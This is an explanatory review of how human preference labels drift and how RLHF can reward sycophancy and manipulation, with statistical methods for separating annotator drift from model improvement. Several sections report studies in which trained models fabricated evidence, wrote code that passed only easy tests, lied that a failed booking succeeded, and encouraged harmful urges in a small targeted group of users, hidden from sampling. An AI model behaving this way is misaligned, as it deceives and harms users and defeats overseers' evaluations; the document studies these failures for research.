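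OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. These tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same approval that the update had been trained on. By contrast, version 12 of Meta's character chatbot had done badly in its live test. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

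Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a person who enjoys being told that a bad business plan is brilliant may click the thumbs-up long before the plan fails.

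The episode shows that a model can pass tests of user approval and still behave in ways its developer considers unacceptable. It is weaker evidence about what caused the behavior. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. The company also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

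### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Annotators who check for correctness can still approve a wrong answer if it is persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this mistake more common, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

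For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a general reward model, based on people's choices between chatbots, and another on a reward model made for this task. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Annotators' error rate, before and after | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
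| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The models trained on the reading task made up evidence or quoted selectively. In the programming task, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people wrote about two simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its code was more difficult to read.

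The reading results now look much less general than they first did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story and the policy received only its beginning. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised one, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to score well. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

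They then repeated one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. The full critique on ICLR Blogposts doesn't repeat the human study or the task-specific case. For programming, it reports only smaller checks, which showed that the training set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

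The experiment supports only the narrower finding that people approved more wrong answers after a policy had trained on a reward that couldn't detect mistakes. This needn't happen in ordinary preference training when the correct answer is available and the reward model can recognise it. But some real requests resemble the flawed experiment. If a user asks for a legal argument and the annotator can't look up the cases, a convincing fabrication may score as well as a sound argument. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish users' feedback from that of paid annotators.

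### Simulated users who are easy to fool

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the more worrying case of training on users' own ratings. A language model simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. In each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the latest ratings, using a method that needs only individual good and bad examples, not paired ones.

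In one set-up, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another set-up, the user described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Despite its safety training, the chatbot learned to encourage the user within a few rounds.

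The researchers then made only some of the simulated users reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would be hard to catch by sampling, because a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change, and mixing safety data into the training improved the test results more than the behaviour. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

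These results show how ratings of this kind can affect training, but they don't measure how often real people give such ratings. The background descriptions also made vulnerable users easy to identify, because the researchers had asked for traits that implied the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users may give fewer clues, although a chatbot with months of someone's conversations in memory could have many more.

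### When the model changes what people want

A model could also change the preferences that its developer is trying to measure. Suppose people who have never used a chatbot want a warmth of 3 out of 10, and each point of warmth in the chatbot they use raises what they want by half a point:

warmth wanted = 3 + 0.5 × warmth of the chatbot

The developer first asks non-users how warm a chatbot should be and builds one with a warmth of 3. Its users come to want 4.5, so the developer gives the next version a warmth of 4.5. Users of that version want 5.25, and the warmth keeps rising towards 6 with each round. It would stop changing at 6, because people who use a chatbot with a warmth of 6 want 6.

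Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes what it predicts, as a traffic forecast does when it sends drivers down a different road. A stable point is a model that a developer would get again by retraining on the feedback it produces. Wolf and colleagues' stable reward model is similar, but only the answers change, not the people. Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. If each point of warmth raised what people wanted by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the second version would have a warmth of 6.6 and the third would reach the top of the scale.

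At a stable point the labels look excellent, but they show only that the model suits people as they are now. If a developer kept the warmth at 3, users would want 4.5 and say so in every survey. By their own ratings 6 is better, but it is twice the warmth they would have rated best before they had used any chatbot.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He would score the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total becomes positive from the third theory onward, so the system is rewarded for converting him. Bob would object to all of this before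 his conversion, but afterward he would object if the system stopped showing him conspiracy theories.

They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences the system should serve:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their view at the end | Ignores everything they objected to along the way |
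| Their view at the start | Can lock in early opinions, or lead to a life they come to hate |
| The views they would have had without the system | Can't help them improve on those views, and may still push them elsewhere |
| Their view at each moment, with no influence on it allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Their immediate reaction only | Limits what the system can do, and quick forms of influence still pay |
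| One set of views chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and acting on it may still change the person |
| Every view they could come to hold, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues place ordinary RLHF closest to the second row, because annotators judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. It also partly resembles the sixth row, because it usually rewards one reply at a time. Rewarding longer-term results doesn't reliably help. It can discourage clickbait, which loses readers' trust, but it can also encourage slow persuasion.

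Regular retraining may not help Bob either. Once he believes the conspiracy theories, he will favor them in his new labels, and the next round of training will fit the policy to his new preferences. This can happen even if nobody rewards the system for converting him.

This theoretical argument shows that common objectives can reward a system for influencing preferences that are open to influence, but it doesn't measure how much chatbots change what people want. Such change isn't always bad. A person who asks a tutor for the answers may later be glad to have learned to work them out, and a system that avoided any influence could never teach that person to do so.

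### What people keep

Users can also shape the next model without rating anything. People post some of a chatbot's answers online and discard the rest, and developers may later train on the posted answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data that included text people had produced with GPT-3.

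Training a model to imitate only the answers that pass a filter is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, makes the model more likely to repeat each answer, in proportion to the answer's reward. If kept answers get a reward of 1 and discarded answers get 0, the discarded answers have no effect, and the update is the same, apart from its size, as ordinary imitation of the kept ones. This still holds when the data include older models' answers, provided the answers are suitably weighted.

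Small differences in which answers people post can therefore build up across versions of a model, even if nobody decides to reward a particular style. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are cautious, and people post 30% of the confident ones and 10% of the cautious ones. Confident answers then make up 75% of the posts. If each new version exactly imitates the posts from the previous one, and people go on choosing in the same way, the share of confident answers is 75% in the second version, 90% in the third and 96% in the fourth.

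Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and replaced users with software that checked each solution. They filtered the solutions from all earlier versions, training each new version only on the shortest correct one for each task. After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two kinds of puzzle and by 401% in the third. In the block-stacking puzzles, the model went from 52 solved tasks to 154 with the filter, but only to 79 without it, even though the unfiltered version trained on about 11 times as many examples.

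Most of the effect therefore came from the selection, which favored correct solutions because the software accepted only those. People post answers for many reasons besides correctness, such as humor or support for their side of an argument. The study doesn't measure those choices or show that they have changed any commercial model. If they do, the developer will have trouble correcting the problem. OpenAI could give thumbs-up data less weight because it had added that reward itself, but a developer who trains on web pages has no record of the answers that people chose not to post.

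## How can drift be told apart from a real change in the model?

When ratings go up after a round of training, the obvious explanation is that the model has improved. But a new round usually brings new prompts as well, and perhaps new annotators or new guidelines. If these effects simply add up, the change in the average rating is

Δrating = Δmodel + Δprompts + Δannotators + Δpool + Δguidelines

Here Δannotators is the change in standards among people who labelled in both rounds, and Δpool is the effect of some people leaving and others joining. The developer observes only the total. A rise of half a point could come entirely from better answers, from easier prompts, or from newcomers who rate more generously. More ratings of the same kind would measure the total more precisely but would not show how much each cause contributed.

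### Comparisons that separate the causes

To find the size of one effect, a developer has to hold the others still.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items, labelled again in each round | Prompts and outputs | Annotators, pool and guidelines combined |
| Hidden repeats, which one person labels twice without being told | Prompts, outputs and person | Annotator drift, plus any change in guidelines between the two labels |
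| Old and new models, judged in the same week on the same prompts | Prompts, annotators and guidelines | The change in the model, by current standards |
| Overlapping pools, in which returning annotators and newcomers judge the same outputs | Prompts, outputs, guidelines and date | The effect of the newcomers |
| Old and new guidelines, assigned to annotators at random | Prompts, outputs, pool and date | The effect of the guidelines |

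Suppose the average rating rises from 6.0 to 6.6 while the guidelines stay the same. Returning annotators rate the anchor items 0.1 higher than before. Newcomers, who supply half of the new ratings, rate the same items 0.7 higher than the returning annotators do. Assuming the annotators who left had rated like those who stayed, the average rating of the anchor items rises by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.45. The remaining 0.15 comes from changes in the model and the prompts. To separate these, the developer has the old model answer the new prompts, and the current annotators rate its answers 6.55 on average. The new model is therefore only 0.05 better, and easier prompts account for the other 0.10. Hiring new annotators accounts for 0.35 of the 0.6 increase, which is more than half.

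This subtraction fails if annotators' standards change more for some answers than for others. For example, if annotators become more tolerant of long answers but all the anchors are short, the anchors would show no drift. A developer can reduce this risk by adding some current outputs to the anchor set in each round and keeping some of the old anchors.

The most direct test for a release decision is to have annotators judge the old and new models in the same week, because a general rise in leniency affects both. This comparison still measures progress by current standards, and annotators whose priorities have changed may now reject answers they once preferred.

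Before launching its character chatbots, Meta had annotators compare new versions with GPT-4o over a period of months, and also with their immediate predecessors. Nie and colleagues report that annotators preferred version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and version 7 46.2% of the time. A growing taste for Meta's style could have contributed to that rise. Against their immediate predecessors, new versions were preferred between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gain against GPT-4o would require each of the four later versions to beat the previous one about 52.3% of the time. That is near the top of the reported range, so the two sets of results are barely compatible without any drift. This is a weak check, because sampling error alone could hide differences this small.

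### How many repeats are enough?

Random error makes people change labels in both directions, while drift makes one direction more common. If an annotator changes a share f of n repeated labels at random, the net shift has a standard error of

√(f / n)

With 80 repeats and 20% of labels changing, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so only a net shift of about 10 points could be distinguished from chance. Detecting a 5-point shift four times out of five would take about 630 repeats. One annotator would lose a lot of working time supplying that many, so a developer would usually have to combine repeats from many people. That would measure their average drift, not each person's.

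*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* had only 80 repeats for each of its two annotators, but it also guarded against drift by mixing excerpts from 2019 and 2026 papers in random order. Drift would then shift the share of "annoying" labels in both groups, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The researchers also kept some 2019 excerpts in the second batch because a change in the mix can alter people's standards. A developer can similarly put answers from old and new models in one shuffled queue.

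Annotators who recognise a repeated item may give their earlier label again to stay consistent, which hides drift. A longer gap between repeats makes recognition less likely, but it gives annotators more time to learn something relevant.

Most existing preference data don't support even a simple check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that widely used datasets lack the repeated items and timing information that researchers would need. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the annotators. Without annotator identities, researchers can't tell whether annotators changed their minds or were replaced.

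Some warning signs don't require repeated items. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, most clearly for two of the annotators. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This could mean the annotators had stopped thinking about each item.

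But a change in the material could have the same effect. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run length is 1.5. If one label's share grows to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average rises to 1.79 even if everyone works carefully.

Preference labels allow a cleaner version of this test. If software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, a careful annotator's choices of "left" and "right" should form runs with an average length of two, no matter how good the answers are. An annotator who keeps clicking the same side will produce longer runs.

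### Checking anchors without raising false alarms

A developer who checks for drift every day has many chances to mistake a random fluctuation for a change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines this problem for products scored by a language model judge. When the scores fall, the product may have become worse, or an update may have made the judge stricter. Li's method sets aside answers that humans have scored and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect these old answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

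A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test after every new observation. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each test had a 5% error rate, but repeating the test hundreds of times made at least one false alarm much more likely.

In Li's alternative, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets part of the money that the anchor scores have moved. If they haven't, the bets are fair or worse, so the chance of the gambler ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The developer can check the total as often as they like and raise an alarm only when it reaches $20.

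Detecting subtle changes took many anchors and frequent rescoring. Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another that scored answers higher on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, it detected the change in every run on chatbot answers and in 83% of runs on summaries.

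Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In another simulation, Li made the judge much harsher but left the product unchanged. With the smaller anchor set, the main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did, and the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

The same approach could monitor human annotators, though they can't rescore the same answers hundreds of times without remembering them. The approach also assumes that the original human scores are still the right standard. If a medical guideline changes, an annotator who follows the new one will start to disagree with those scores, and the alarm will detect a real change but wrongly suggest that the annotator has become less accurate.

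### Sixty-three scientists and one unchanged idea

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used an anchor to test whether fitting an AI system to people's ratings produced a real improvement. They recruited 63 researchers, including 21 faculty members, from six departments at Duke University. Each person rated seven research ideas in each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Six ideas came from a language model. The seventh, the anchor, came from a published paper in the person's field and stayed the same in both waves, though nobody knew that an idea would be repeated.

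The researchers put all the ideas into the same format and shuffled them. Participants scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and also rated it on eight traits, including originality, clarity and feasibility.

A language model wrote a pool of 100 ideas for each faculty member. For the first wave, an automated evaluator chose six ideas from each pool, using weights that the researchers had set by hand. The researchers then adjusted the evaluator to match the faculty members' first-wave ratings, and it chose six ideas from the same pool for the second wave. The language model didn't change, so the second wave tested whether selection had improved.

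| Change in overall quality between waves | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated ideas | +0.29 | – |
| Unchanged human-written idea | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| AI-generated ideas after subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea | −0.16 | −0.77 to 0.45 |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't firmly support their conclusion that adjusting the evaluator produced only a transient gain, which disappeared once they accounted for the shift in people's standards. The unchanged idea's rise could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). Across eight ways of treating outliers, the estimated rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 and the P value from 0.036 to 0.226, so whether the rise is statistically significant depends on how outliers are treated.

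The corrected estimate is also very uncertain. Its interval includes both zero and the full uncorrected gain of 0.29. Most of this uncertainty comes from relying on one anchor, whose own interval is nearly as wide. With the same design and noise, detecting a true gain of 0.29 four times out of five would take about 550 participants. Giving each person several anchors would reduce the number needed, because random errors in the anchor ratings would partly cancel out.

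The ideas that recurred by chance offer another check. On average, 2.78 of each person's six AI-generated ideas appeared in both waves. The ideas that appeared in only one wave improved by 0.57, against 0.29 for the whole set. Taking the average overlap for everyone, the recurring ideas must therefore have changed by about

(0.29 − 0.54 × 0.57) / 0.46 ≈ −0.03

This calculation is rough because the overlap varied from person to person. But if standards had risen by 0.44 for every idea, the scores of these unchanged ideas should have risen too. Using them as the anchor would leave almost all of the 0.57 gain. Selection could have distorted the result slightly, because the adjusted evaluator had learned from first-wave ratings and may have kept some ideas that had scored well by luck. Zhang and colleagues corrected the 0.57 using only the human-written anchor, which reduced it to 0.12 (P = 0.70).

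People may also have found the unchanged idea clearer the second time because they had read it before. If so, the correction subtracts a benefit of rereading from new ideas that nobody had reread. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking a separate group of 24 researchers to rate all seven ideas twice. Their ratings rose by only 0.13, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. This gives little sign of either a familiarity effect or drift, since these researchers' standards also had time to change between the waves.

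The study provides better evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The test-retest reliability of overall quality was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise. They found no significant change in how much weight people gave the eight qualities. If that holds more generally, comparing two ideas side by side would avoid much of the problem.

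A stronger second wave would mix ideas from the old and adjusted evaluators in the same survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a design, in which a deliberately reversed evaluator chooses some of the ideas. Any difference between the groups of ideas would then come from how the evaluators chose them, even if every participant had become more generous.

### Estimating each person's severity

Exam boards often can't have every marker read the same essays, so they use statistical models to separate the quality of the essays from the severity of the markers. The standard one is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models who score summaries from 1 to 5:

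log[P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

- θ_i is the quality of summary i.
- ρ_r is the severity of rater r.
- δ_d is how hard it is to score well on quality d, such as accuracy or fluency.
- τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up.

If the right-hand side is zero, the rater is equally likely to give either of the two neighbouring scores. If it is 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. A rater one unit more severe would bring it back to zero for the same summary. Quality and severity are therefore on the same scale, and the fitted model can estimate how good a summary is after allowing for who judged it.

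The model describes each rater by a single level of severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the method to hate speech, explains that this tradition requires the data to fit the model, whereas most statisticians would adjust the model to fit the data. A poor fit can help reveal a change in a rater that a single severity level doesn't capture. For example, if a rater starts to care more about accuracy and less about warmth, their scores will differ systematically from the model's predictions.

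To study drift, researchers can replace ρ_r with ρ_{r,t}, the severity of rater r during period t. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used Rasch methods to look for changes other than in severity among people who marked the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some became more or less accurate as the marking went on, and others changed how they used the scale.

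Estimating every period separately wastes information, because someone who was strict on Monday will probably be strict on Tuesday. A Bayesian extension of the model therefore assumes that

ρ_{r,t} ~ Normal(ρ_{r,t−1}, σ_r)

In this model, a rater's severity today is centred on yesterday's, with a typical change of σ_r. The model estimates a separate σ_r for each rater, which is small for steady raters and large for erratic ones.

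Suppose a rater's severity was 0 yesterday, and today's scores alone give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4. If σ_r is 0.2, the combined estimate is only 0.16, because a jump of 0.8 would be unlikely. If σ_r is 0.8, the combined estimate is 0.64. The assumption helps most when each rater gives few scores per period.

It doesn't remove the need for anchors. Suppose every output judged in June is new. Adding one unit to the quality of all the June outputs and one unit to every rater's June severity leaves all the predictions unchanged:

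(θ_i + 1) − (ρ_{r,t} + 1) = θ_i − ρ_{r,t}

Unchanged scores can't show whether the model improved while the raters became stricter, or neither happened. Assuming that severity changes slowly would favour one answer, but that answer would come from the assumption, not the data. Exam boards can avoid the problem by distributing essays at random over the marking period, so that the average essay is about as good on Friday as on Monday. A preference-learning loop is designed to make later answers better, so a developer needs to mix old answers in with the new ones.

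The data must also record who gave each score and when, and raters must score some of the same outputs. If two groups of raters never judge the same outputs, and the developer hasn't divided the outputs between them at random, a strict group judging good outputs can give the same scores as a lenient group judging bad ones.

### Adapting the method to preference labels

The Rasch model needs changes before it can describe comparisons, because a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers. What matters instead is a change in priorities. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward that depends on the annotator's state. A developer could replace that state with the annotator's identity and the date, and follow one feature of the answers, such as length:

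log[P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = θ_A − θ_B + w_{r,t} · (f_A − f_B)

Here f is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and w_{r,t} is the weight that annotator r gives to length at time t. The developer could let this weight change gradually, as severity does in the extended Rasch model.

If answer A is 100 words longer than answer B and equally good otherwise, an annotator with a length weight of 0.2 will choose A 55% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.8 will choose it 69% of the time. Estimating such a change in weight would take a lot of labels. Even if the developer already knew the quality of every answer, 100 comparisons per round with a 100-word difference would measure the change in weight only to within about 0.55.

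Anchors are still necessary, and they must be pairs that differ in length. Otherwise, a general shift in favour of long answers could look like an improvement in the long answers. The developer must also choose which features to track. A model that tracks only length would fail to detect that annotators had come to like emojis, or might attribute that change to their taste for length if emojis tend to appear in longer answers.

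### Why a failing reward model doesn't reveal the cause

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project shows how difficult diagnosis becomes without anchors. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models on successively larger sets of labels and tested each one on four batches of comparisons. The table gives their accuracy on replies from finished conversations:

| Latest labels used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
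|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did well on the batches it had trained on and much worse on the next one. But the September model was no worse in December than in October. If annotators' standards had moved steadily in one direction, its accuracy should have kept falling. An abrupt difference between batches fits the pattern better, though it could lie in the prompts, the replies or the labelling.

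The September reward model's accuracy could fall to 57% in October for either of two reasons. The October policy might write a new kind of reply, and the reward model has never learned how people judge it, even though nobody's standards changed. Or the replies might stay much the same while new annotators prefer shorter ones. In both cases, training on October's labels would repair the accuracy.

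The December model's good results on old batches don't distinguish drift from a real change either, because the model may have learned to apply a different standard to each batch's style of reply.

Relabelling some old pairs would help separate these explanations. In December, Meta could have asked its current annotators to judge a sample of the September comparisons without showing them the original labels. If the September reward model still matched about 72% of their choices, the labelling had probably changed little, and the cause was the prompts or replies. If it matched only 57%, the annotators, the pool or the guidelines must have changed. Meta could then have had the September policy answer December's prompts, to separate the effect of the new prompts from the effect of the new policy.

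### Drift can be very small

Some well-run projects have found little drift. Researchers at Measurement Incorporated, a testing company, studied scoring from 2016 to 2018 in an exam programme covering several US states. As anchors, they used responses to which experts had already given an agreed score. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Markers became slightly harsher on short English answers, and on essays they became either slightly harsher or moderately more lenient, depending on the quality they were judging.

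The combined effect on students' results was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points, or under a quarter of 1% of the range. The effect may have been small partly because harsher and more lenient scoring offset each other in the total. A chatbot developer who trains on each kind of judgement separately wouldn't benefit from this offsetting.

*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) also found little change within a single project. Two people and a GPT model labelled 1,296 items, and the researchers tracked the differences between their labels over time. Software flagged two to four local shifts for each pair of raters, but none lasted. Two people who drift in the same direction can still agree, so the comparison with the GPT model is more informative, provided the model stayed the same.

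These tasks had clearer standards than most preference labelling, and the material didn't improve in response to the labels. The results still give developers good reason to measure drift before building an elaborate correction for it. If the anchors barely move, subtracting their change may add more noise than it removes, as it probably did in the study of scientists.

The smaller the improvement a developer is trying to measure, the less drift they can tolerate. Meta's annotators preferred each new pre-launch version to the previous one by at most 52.5% to 47.5%. If a change in the annotators' tastes had moved the win rate against GPT-4o by two percentage points between versions, that shift would have been about as large as a typical improvement in the model.

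## How should training treat old labels when preferences have moved?

When anchor items show that annotators now judge the same answers differently, a developer has to decide what to do with its old labels. Keeping them reduces random error, but they may record a preference that people no longer have.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels in each of ten rounds, with annotators choosing between short and long answers. Annotators prefer the short answer 65% of the time in the first seven rounds and 45% of the time in the last three. Pooling all 10,000 labels gives a 59% preference for the short answer, even though annotators now prefer the long one more often. Using only the last round gives 45%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Halving a label's weight with each round of age, so that a label from round nine counts half as much as one from round ten, gives about 47.5%, with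 a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

| Labels used | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error, 1,000 labels a round | Typical error, 100 labels a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds, equally | 59% | 0.5 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| All ten rounds, halving with age | 47.5% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Last three rounds, equally | 45% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Last round only | 45% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

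The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the true 45%, so it includes both random error and bias from outdated labels. With 1,000 labels a round, using the last round alone gives a smaller error than halving, but below about 270 labels a round, halving is better. Real projects spread their labels over so many kinds of choice that most will get far fewer than 270, so discounting is probably more useful in practice than the 1,000-label case suggests. Using only the last three rounds gives the smallest error, but the developer would have to know that the change came after round seven to pick them.

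Halving also recovers faster than pooling. It brings the estimate down to half within two rounds of the change, while pooling takes 21 rounds, similar to the delay when a new group of annotators takes over. Until the estimate recovers, policy training magnifies the error. With the penalty β at 0.1, training on the pooled labels would multiply the odds of a short answer by about 38, while training on current preferences would divide them by about seven.

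If preferences haven't moved, discounting old labels only wastes data. Halving their weight each round gives 10,000 labels the precision of about 3,000. Wolf and colleagues simulated an annotator whose preferences never changed, and pooling every label worked best.

### Discounting labels by age

Son and colleagues built this kind of discount into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO. They use a Bradley-Terry model whose reward, r(x, y, t), depends on the date. The new policy will serve people at the present time, T, so the developer needs only the current reward, r(x, y, T). Son and colleagues don't try to reconstruct how the reward moved. They fit the current reward to labels from every date, but give older labels less weight:

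loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log P_T(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The sum runs over all the labels. P_T is the Bradley-Terry probability under the current reward, t is the date of each label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from time T − 1, get full weight. With γ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight roughly every 13.5 time steps. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the standard DPO loss. The method otherwise works like standard DPO, except that it also needs a date for each label.

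They also prove a limit on the policy's regret, which is the average reward it loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ d · √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B is the total distance that the best policy's parameters travel over the whole period. The preference can move suddenly or gradually, as long as the total stays within B.

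The proof assumes a simple class of policies, in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of its features. It also assumes that the starting policy's answers vary in every feature, that each time step supplies a minimum number of labels, and that the developer knows B. The recommended discount, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), depends on B, so a developer who has never measured drift can't calculate it.

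Under this bound, halving the regret takes 16 times as many labels, whereas methods for fixed preferences typically need only four times as many. The guarantee also becomes useless if annotators keep drifting at a steady rate, because the total drift B then grows in proportion to the number of labels n, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound improves with more data only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n.

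### Tests with manufactured drift

In a small simulation without a language model, Son and colleagues kept a preference fixed for 33 time steps, changed it gradually over the next 33, and then held it fixed again. Discounting old labels was more than 80% accurate on current preferences for any discount factor γ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window, which drops all labels older than a cutoff, eventually did about as well with the right cutoff, but its results depended more on the cutoff than discounting's did on γ.

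For sudden drift, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. The labels came from one reward model until step 51, 66 or 81, when a different one took over. When the reward models disagreed about nearly every pair and the switch came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preference, and the discounted version was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. Discounting helped because it gave the new labels more weight. After a switch at step 81, they make up 20% of the data but carry about 65% of the weight when γ is 0.95. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of pairs, and discounting did no visible harm when there was no drift.

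The researchers created drift by gradually replacing American opinions in survey data on global issues with those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting old labels kept accuracy above 60%, against about 55% for the standard methods. In another dataset, labels moved from a helpfulness score to a safety score, and discounting led by more than 10 points.

All of these shifts were larger and tidier than a developer is likely to see. Replacing a reward model with one that ranks 95% of pairs differently is close to having an annotator reverse nearly every preference overnight. In some tests, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know.

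*PEARL* (2026) examines the case where only some users' preferences change. Forgetting everyone's old labels would then discard good data from the rest, so its method adjusts how much it forgets based on its prediction errors. In one test, 75% of users reversed their preferences over three periods and then stopped changing. By the tenth period, the method scored 3.6 points higher than a simpler one. This drift was also simulated, and *PEARL* excluded indefinite drift from the test on the grounds that real preferences settle down. That may be true of a person's taste in films, but it is less safe to assume about annotators who see a retrained model every week.

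### Do old choices lose their value with real people?

*WASP* (2026) provides some evidence from real histories of people's writing, though not of their preference labels. A language model predicted a user's new text after seeing either that user's earlier writing or another person's. The user's most recent writing helped most. For Amazon reviews, the user's oldest writing still gave about 48% of that benefit over another person's text, but for research abstracts it gave only about 7%. Researchers change topics, so their old abstracts may be unhelpful even if their style and standards are the same. Still, no single rate of discounting older writing would have suited both reviews and abstracts.

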